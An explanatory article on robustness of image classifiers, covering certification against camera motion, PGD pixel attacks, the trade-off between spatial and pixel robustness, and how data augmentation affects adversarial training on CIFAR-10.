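The guarantee holds with 99% confidence. The table covers one kind of movement at a time, although the theory also allows certain combinations. Each answer used 1,000 views, which a robot would have to get by shaking its camera or rendering them from a complete 3D model of its surroundings. The researchers also tried smoothing on a real robot arm, with ten views per answer and no certificates. Smoothing improved accuracy under the worst of ten small movements by 0.1 to 3.5 percentage points. The test had only 114 positions, so the largest gain means about four more pictures were classified correctly.

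*Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of views needed by adding noise to the pixels and using a fixed set of views prepared in advance. For movements of up to 1 cm towards or away from the object, it needed about 3,500 views instead of 10,000. The new method certified 39.2% of test pictures, compared with 49.1% for the earlier method, using networks that hadn't trained on camera movements. The "approximately 80% certified accuracy" reported in the abstract is a percentage of the earlier method's result. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't validated the method in the real world.

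*Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* argues that probabilistic guarantees may not be enough where safety is critical, because some pictures can be certified by mistake. It proposes deterministic proofs instead, but these currently work on a much smaller scale. One of the tests in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses the same simulated room, with networks of four or six convolutional layers and pictures of 32 by 56 pixels. Typical camera movements in this test are a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025°, while the probabilistic certificates cover distances 10,000 times as large.

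More recent work studies cases with simpler geometry or more direct consequences. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) computes pixel limits for homographies, which exactly reproduce the effect of camera movement when the scene is flat. A runway seen from the air is nearly flat. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) extends certification from what a robot recognises to the actions it takes.

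## Does it protect against small pixel changes chosen by an attacker?

Random rotation, zoom and shift give practically no protection against an attacker who can change every pixel slightly. In strong tests on CIFAR-10, networks trained with standard augmentation get almost every picture wrong. In adversarial training, where a network trains on attacks against itself, the same alterations help it resist attacks on pictures it hasn't seen before.

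### Why tiny changes add up

In the usual version of this attack, the attacker adds a number $\delta_j$ to each value in the picture, and no single change may exceed a bound $\epsilon$:

$$|\delta_j| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } j$$

Image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide these values by 255. A bound of 4/255 therefore lets each value rise or fall by up to four steps, which a person would hardly notice.

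A very simple classifier shows why such small changes matter. Suppose it multiplies each value $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$, adds up the results and answers "dog" if the total is positive:

$$s(x) = \sum_j w_j x_j$$

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Let every weight be either 0.001 or −0.001. To lower the score, the attacker reduces each value with a positive weight by 4/255 and raises each value with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change moves the score by less than 0.00002, but they all push in the same direction, so together they lower it by

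$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \frac{4}{255} \approx 2.36$$

A photograph with a score of 2 ends up at −0.36, and the classifier no longer labels it a dog. If the signs of the changes were random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only $\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.001 \times 4/255$, or about 0.006. The aligned change moves the score 388 times as far, although both alter every value by the same amount. A classifier can therefore be very stable under random noise and still be easy to attack.

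Real networks aren't linear, but *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) cites earlier observations that networks behave almost linearly close to a given picture. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), exploits this. It works like the gradient attack that Engstrom and colleagues tried on rotations, except that it changes every pixel value a little at each step and moves any value that has passed the bound back within it. Gradient search works very well on pixels, though it often got stuck on rotations.

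Rotation, zoom, and horizontal and vertical shifts are set by only four numbers. The software can make millions of copies by varying them without ever producing the attacker's pattern. Many of the copies differ from the original by far more than 4/255, but the attack depends more on the direction of the change than on its size.

Even perfect invariance to shifts wouldn't protect against small pixel changes. Suppose all the weights in the simple classifier are 0.001. Its score is then 0.001 times the sum of all the values, which a cyclic shift doesn't change. But darkening every value by four steps lowers the score by 2.36. To protect this classifier, training would have to reduce the sum of the weights' sizes, $\sum_j |w_j|$, relative to the classifier's scores on photographs, and training on shifted copies doesn't favor such a reduction.

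### How augmented networks do under strong attacks

Tramèr and Boneh trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 in several ways. They attacked 1,000 test images with PGD at a bound of 4/255, using 100 steps and 20 starting points. They also tried every rotation and shift in Engstrom and colleagues' search. I calculated two of the figures in the last column from the paper's averages.

| Training | Correct under pixel attack | Correct under worst rotation and shift |
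|---|---|---|
| Random crops and mirroring | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| Worst of ten rotations and shifts | 0.0% | about 83% |
| Pixel attacks | 71.0% | about 9% |

The network trained with crops and mirroring classified 95.7% of unaltered pictures correctly, but none of the attacked ones. Training on the hardest of ten rotations and shifts made a network much more robust to those changes, but it got every picture wrong under the pixel attack. Adversarial training on pixel attacks raised accuracy under attack to 71.0%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell only to 92.0%.

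Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with and without random rotations through any angle, then attacked both versions with PGD at a bound of 8/255. Accuracy under attack was 0.05% without rotation and 0.00% with it. Both versions apparently also trained on random crops and mirroring, so the comparison measures what rotation adds to the usual alterations.

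Under attacks with a bound of 8/255, the network had almost no accuracy left to lose, so these attacks can't show whether training on rotated images made it any worse. Kamath and colleagues used weaker attacks and found that robustness fell steadily as they widened the range of rotations in training. The average pixel change needed to alter the network's answer also shrank.

A formula from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, helps explain how a network can be so accurate and so vulnerable. It splits the error under attack into two parts:

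$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of pictures that the network gets wrong before any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that are close enough to another category for an allowed change to make it switch. The network trained with crops and mirroring had a natural error of 4.3% and a boundary error of 95.7%. Removing all of the natural error through better augmentation would not, by itself, have reduced the boundary error. With adversarial training, natural error was 8.0% and boundary error was 21.0%.

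### Does resisting rotation make pixel attacks easier?

Rotation in training could do more than fail to help. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for a certain kind of artificial data, a classifier can't resist both pixel changes and shifts or rotations well. Each example belongs to category $y$, which is either 1 or −1, and consists of one strong clue $x_0$ and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(y, \frac{1}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{\alpha y}{\sqrt{d}}, 1\right)$$

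Here $\mathcal{N}(m, v)$ is a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $v$, and $\alpha$ sets how informative the clues are. The clues sit on a grid, like pixels. If $\alpha = 2$ and $d = 10{,}000$, the strong clue averages 1 or −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and its sign gives the right category 97.7% of the time. Each weak clue averages only 0.02 or −0.02, with a standard deviation of 1, so it's almost useless by itself. But the sign of the sum of all 10,000 weak clues is also right 97.7% of the time.

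The pixel attacker can change every clue by up to 0.04, which is enough to shift the weak clues' average from 0.02 to −0.02, so their sum gives the wrong category 97.7% of the time. The strong clue hardly changes, and a classifier that uses only this clue is still right 97.3% of the time.

The spatial attacker can't change any values but can move the strong clue to one of $N$ positions, where $N$ is 49 for shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction. A classifier that relies on the strong clue being in its usual place now gets a weak clue there, and the attacker can almost always choose a move that gives this weak clue the wrong sign. A classifier that adds up only the clues outside those 49 positions is practically unaffected. Each strategy therefore works against only one of the two attackers.

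The theorem extends this to every possible classifier. If $\epsilon$ is twice the weak clues' average, the mean of the error rates under the two attacks is at least

$$\frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

The last term is a constant divided by $\sqrt{N}$, so the limit approaches 50%, no better than guessing, only when the attacker can choose from many positions.

Kamath and colleagues prove a related result for random rotations, using data in which the weak clues form a pattern that rotation disturbs. If the strong clue is right with probability $p$ and the classifier is right on a share $a$ of rotated inputs, its accuracy under pixel attack can be at most

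$$1 - \frac{(1-p)\,a}{p}$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $a = 0.9$, that is 61%. In the supplement to *Can we have it all?*, the pixel changes are at most $4/\sqrt{d}$, which is again twice the average size of a weak clue.

### What the theorem leaves open about photographs

These proofs don't show that a classifier of real photographs has to face the same trade-off. In the artificial data, the only strong clue is a single value, and the weak clues are independent of each other. In a photograph, a dog covers thousands of neighbouring pixels that move together when the picture shifts. People can recognise a dog in a picture that is slightly tilted and slightly noisy, so photographs evidently contain clues that survive both changes. Tramèr and Boneh describe their data as much simpler than real data, and suggest only that today's networks may rely on superficial patterns that resemble it.

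Their experiments also found a much milder conflict than the one in the theorem. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on both kinds of attack, using whichever was harder for each picture. When an attacker could choose either kind, this network got 65.7% of pictures right. A network trained only on pixel attacks got 71.0% right against those attacks. Without any conflict, the network trained on both could have matched that figure, so the conflict lowered accuracy by about five points. An attacker who combined a smaller rotation and shift with a smaller pixel change reduced accuracy further, to 56.0%.

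Some of that drop in accuracy may come from the training method. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 picture leaves black filler at the edges. Tramèr and Boneh point out that a system could easily detect this filler and send each picture to a network specialised for that type of attack, which would give the best possible average accuracy across the two attacks. Their jointly trained network didn't learn to do this. It also classified every training picture correctly, so it had memorised much of what it learned about resisting attacks.

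Kamath and colleagues' full results also suggest that the training procedure matters. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The pixel attack is at 8/255, and the last column is the average over random rotations through any angle.

| Training of VGG16 | Unaltered | Pixel attack | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 0.05% | 34.0% |
| Ordinary with rotation | 85.0% | 0.00% | 83.8% |
| Adversarial | 80.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% |
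| Adversarial with rotation | 54.6% | 32.8% | 53.7% |
| Adversarial, then ordinary with rotation | 85.5% | 0.00% | 84.0% |
| Ordinary with rotation, then gradual | 66.6% | 37.2% | 63.0% |

Adding full rotation to adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack by 12 points, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 25 points. Much of the loss under attack may therefore come from the network getting worse at recognising pictures in general. It had to learn every category at every angle while resisting attacks, and it wasn't very good at recognising even unaltered pictures.

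Training for the two kinds of robustness one after the other didn't work. When an adversarially trained network was then given ordinary training with rotation, it lost all its resistance to pixel attacks. Kamath and colleagues had more success with a gradual method, which started with rotations of up to 120° and pixel changes of up to 2/255, then increased both in stages to 180° and 8/255. When applied to a network already trained on rotations, this method beat adversarial training with full rotation in all three columns.

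They aim for a Pareto-optimal network, meaning that no other network has more of one kind of robustness without having less of the other. The gradual method comes closer to this goal than the simpler combinations, but its accuracy under pixel attack is still nearly eight points below that of adversarial training without rotation. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) also treats the problem as a balance between kinds of robustness.

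This table gives weaker evidence of the reverse conflict, where adversarial training makes networks less robust to rotation. Kamath and colleagues report that networks trained against larger pixel changes were more likely to change their answers when pictures were rotated. But adversarial training reduced accuracy on rotated pictures by only about one point, from 34.0% to 33.1%.

### Why crops help inside adversarial training

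Adversarial training with augmentation alters each picture at random, and then searches for the worst pixel change to the altered copy:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\Big[\max_{|\delta_j| \le \epsilon} L(\theta; t(x_i) + \delta, y_i)\Big]$$

The search for $\delta$ teaches the network to resist attacks. The random transformation $t$ is used to stop the network from learning to resist them only on its training pictures.

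Adversarial training has a serious problem called robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack, after a certain point, keeps rising on the training pictures but falls on new ones. Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, adversarially trained a ResNet-18 with random crops and mirroring. At its best, the network got 48.2% of CIFAR-10 test pictures right under attack, but by the end of training it got only 42.5%. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures rose meanwhile, so an engineer who checked only that would have missed the decline.

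In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) measured how much augmentation helps. They trained a wide ResNet against pixel changes of up to 8/255, stopping when it did best on separate validation pictures. They tested it with the MultiTargeted attack and AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. In the table, "crop" means padding each side by four pixels and cutting out a random square of the original size. CutMix replaces part of one picture with part of another. I calculated the first CutMix figure from a gain reported in the paper.

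| Alterations in adversarial training | Correct under attack | With weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 49.7% |
| Crop | 53.7% | 54.4% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.5% |

Random crops, here shifts of up to four pixels, raised accuracy under attack by 11 points. Tramèr and Boneh's network, which was trained with nearly the same shifts but without attacks, had zero accuracy under attack.

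Random cropping can help when the search supplies harmful pixel changes during training. A crop of a padded picture can come from any of 81 positions, so the 50,000 training pictures become about four million versions. The network can't simply memorise how to resist attacks on each original. It has to learn something that works at all those positions, which is more likely to work on new pictures too. Without the search, the network sees the same four million versions but isn't trained to keep its predictions stable when an attacker changes the pixels.

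More pictures have a similar effect. When Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 images from another collection, robust overfitting disappeared.

Weight averaging replaces the final values of the network's adjustable numbers with a running average over recent training steps. It improved CutMix by about five points and crops by less than one. Rebuffi and colleagues explain that different stages of a CutMix run are about equally robust but fail on different pictures, so averaging combines their strengths. When they compared three stages of one run on 10,000 pictures, each stage failed on an average of 888 that the other two got right. With crops alone, the later stages are less robust, so including them in the average does some harm.

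A larger network with CutMix and weight averaging got 60.1% of pictures right under attack, about three points above the previous best for networks trained without outside pictures, though later networks have beaten it. It got 87.3% of unaltered pictures right, so an attacker could still make it misclassify more than a quarter of all the test pictures that it would otherwise have gotten right. CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, was much harder, and the best network reached 32.4% under AutoAttack.

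### How much alteration is too much?

Earlier researchers had mostly found that going beyond crops and mirroring didn't improve adversarial training if they stopped it at the right moment. Li and Spratling explain these disappointing results by separating how varied the alterations are from how hard they make the pictures to defend. They define hardness using a network adversarially trained without augmentation:

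$$\text{hardness} = \frac{\text{accuracy under attack on the original test pictures}}{\text{accuracy under attack on the altered test pictures}}$$

If the network gets 48% of the original pictures right under attack and 40% of the rotated ones, rotation has a hardness of 1.2.

Moderately hard alterations reduced robust overfitting and usually improved accuracy under attack, but they somewhat lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures. When Li and Spratling made the alterations harder still, both kinds of accuracy fell, even though the network overfitted less. *AROID* (2023), which presents a method for choosing alterations separately for each picture, also warns against alterations that are too hard for the network to learn.

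Variety had fewer drawbacks. Drawing from ten kinds of alteration worked better than using one at the same hardness, and cutting out different parts of a picture worked better than always cutting out the same part. Crops allow more variety than rotations, because a crop of a fixed size can come from many places while a rotation of a fixed size can go only left or right. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) also found that variety helped, using a version of CIFAR-10 in which some categories have far fewer pictures than others. A mixture of the alterations it tested improved robustness, although only changes of contrast did so on their own.

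Li and Spratling used these findings to design a mixture of mirroring, crops placed at random positions, colour and shape changes, and erased patches. The table shows results for their ResNet-18 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Alterations in adversarial training | Best point in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Crops and mirroring | 48.2% | 42.5% |
| AutoAugment added | 49.2% | 48.7% |
| Li and Spratling's mixture | 50.7% | 50.0% |

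Their mixture gave higher accuracy under attack at the end of training than crops and mirroring did at their best. It also slightly raised accuracy on unaltered pictures. The gain under attack was larger on SVHN's house numbers, where accuracy at the best point in training rose from 47.5% to 54.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, it rose by only about one percentage point, though they hadn't adjusted the mixture for those pictures.

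The right amount of augmentation also depends on the network. AutoAugment made the ResNet-18 slightly more robust at its best point but lowered the best result of a much narrower network from 45.1% to 42.6%.

This may explain why Rebuffi and colleagues found that geometric augmentation helped so much, while Kamath and colleagues found it hurt. Moving a picture by a few pixels adds variety without making it much harder to recognise. Rotating it through any angle makes it far harder, and Kamath and colleagues' network was only 54.6% accurate on unaltered pictures after training with such rotations. They didn't measure hardness, so this is an inference, but it fits the results better than a general rule that spatial and pixel robustness must conflict.

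Small rotations and shifts can help when overfitting is the problem. *The Best Defense is a Good Offense* (2023) reports that rotations of up to 10° and shifts of up to 4 pixels improved one of its methods for making classifiers of handwritten digits robust. Without them, the error kept falling on the training images but rose on the validation images. Other methods that left larger errors, and probably overfitted less, gained little or nothing. *Rethinking data augmentation for adversarial robustness* (2023) found that newer augmentations improved robustness only when combined with classical ones such as mirroring and rotation, and could reduce it when used alone.

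### Random alterations at the moment of classification

Some defences randomly rotate, shift or resize each picture just before the network classifies it, without changing how the network is trained. The attacker can't know which alteration will come up, so a pixel change prepared for one may not work for another. These defences can look much stronger than they are when tested with an attack that isn't designed for the randomness.

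The simple linear classifier shows how large the difference can be. Suppose random shifting gives each pixel's weight one sign in 60% of draws and the opposite sign in 40%, independently from one draw to the next. An attacker who works out the best pixel change for a single draw will often push pixels in the wrong direction for the next one, so the change moves the score by an average of 4% of the original 2.36, or about 0.09. An attacker who averages over many draws learns which sign is more common for each pixel and moves the score by 20% of 2.36, or about 0.47. A photograph with an average score of 0.3 would therefore seem safe if tested only with the single-draw attack, even though the averaged attack would succeed.

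As with voting, the attacker can submit the same picture again. If a pixel change works in 30% of draws, accuracy would be 70% in a test that classifies each attacked picture once, but an attacker who submits the picture five times would succeed at least once 83% of the time.

Weak tests have also exaggerated the benefits of augmentation during training. Earlier research credited AutoAugment with greatly improving adversarial training, but Li and Spratling found that the gain almost disappeared under AutoAttack. The network trained with AutoAugment scored 48.7% at the end of training, while the one trained with crops and mirroring scored 48.2% at its best point. AutoAugment prevented most of the decline late in training, but stopping training earlier would have worked nearly as well.

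Tramèr and Boneh found a more extreme case on handwritten digits. They trained a network against attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel, then tested it against attacks that limit the overall size of the change. The network's accuracy was 78.1% under PGD but 14.0% under an attack that used only the network's predictions. The network had learned to ignore small changes to black pixels, so PGD's calculation showed no benefit from changing them, even though larger changes to the same pixels would have fooled it.
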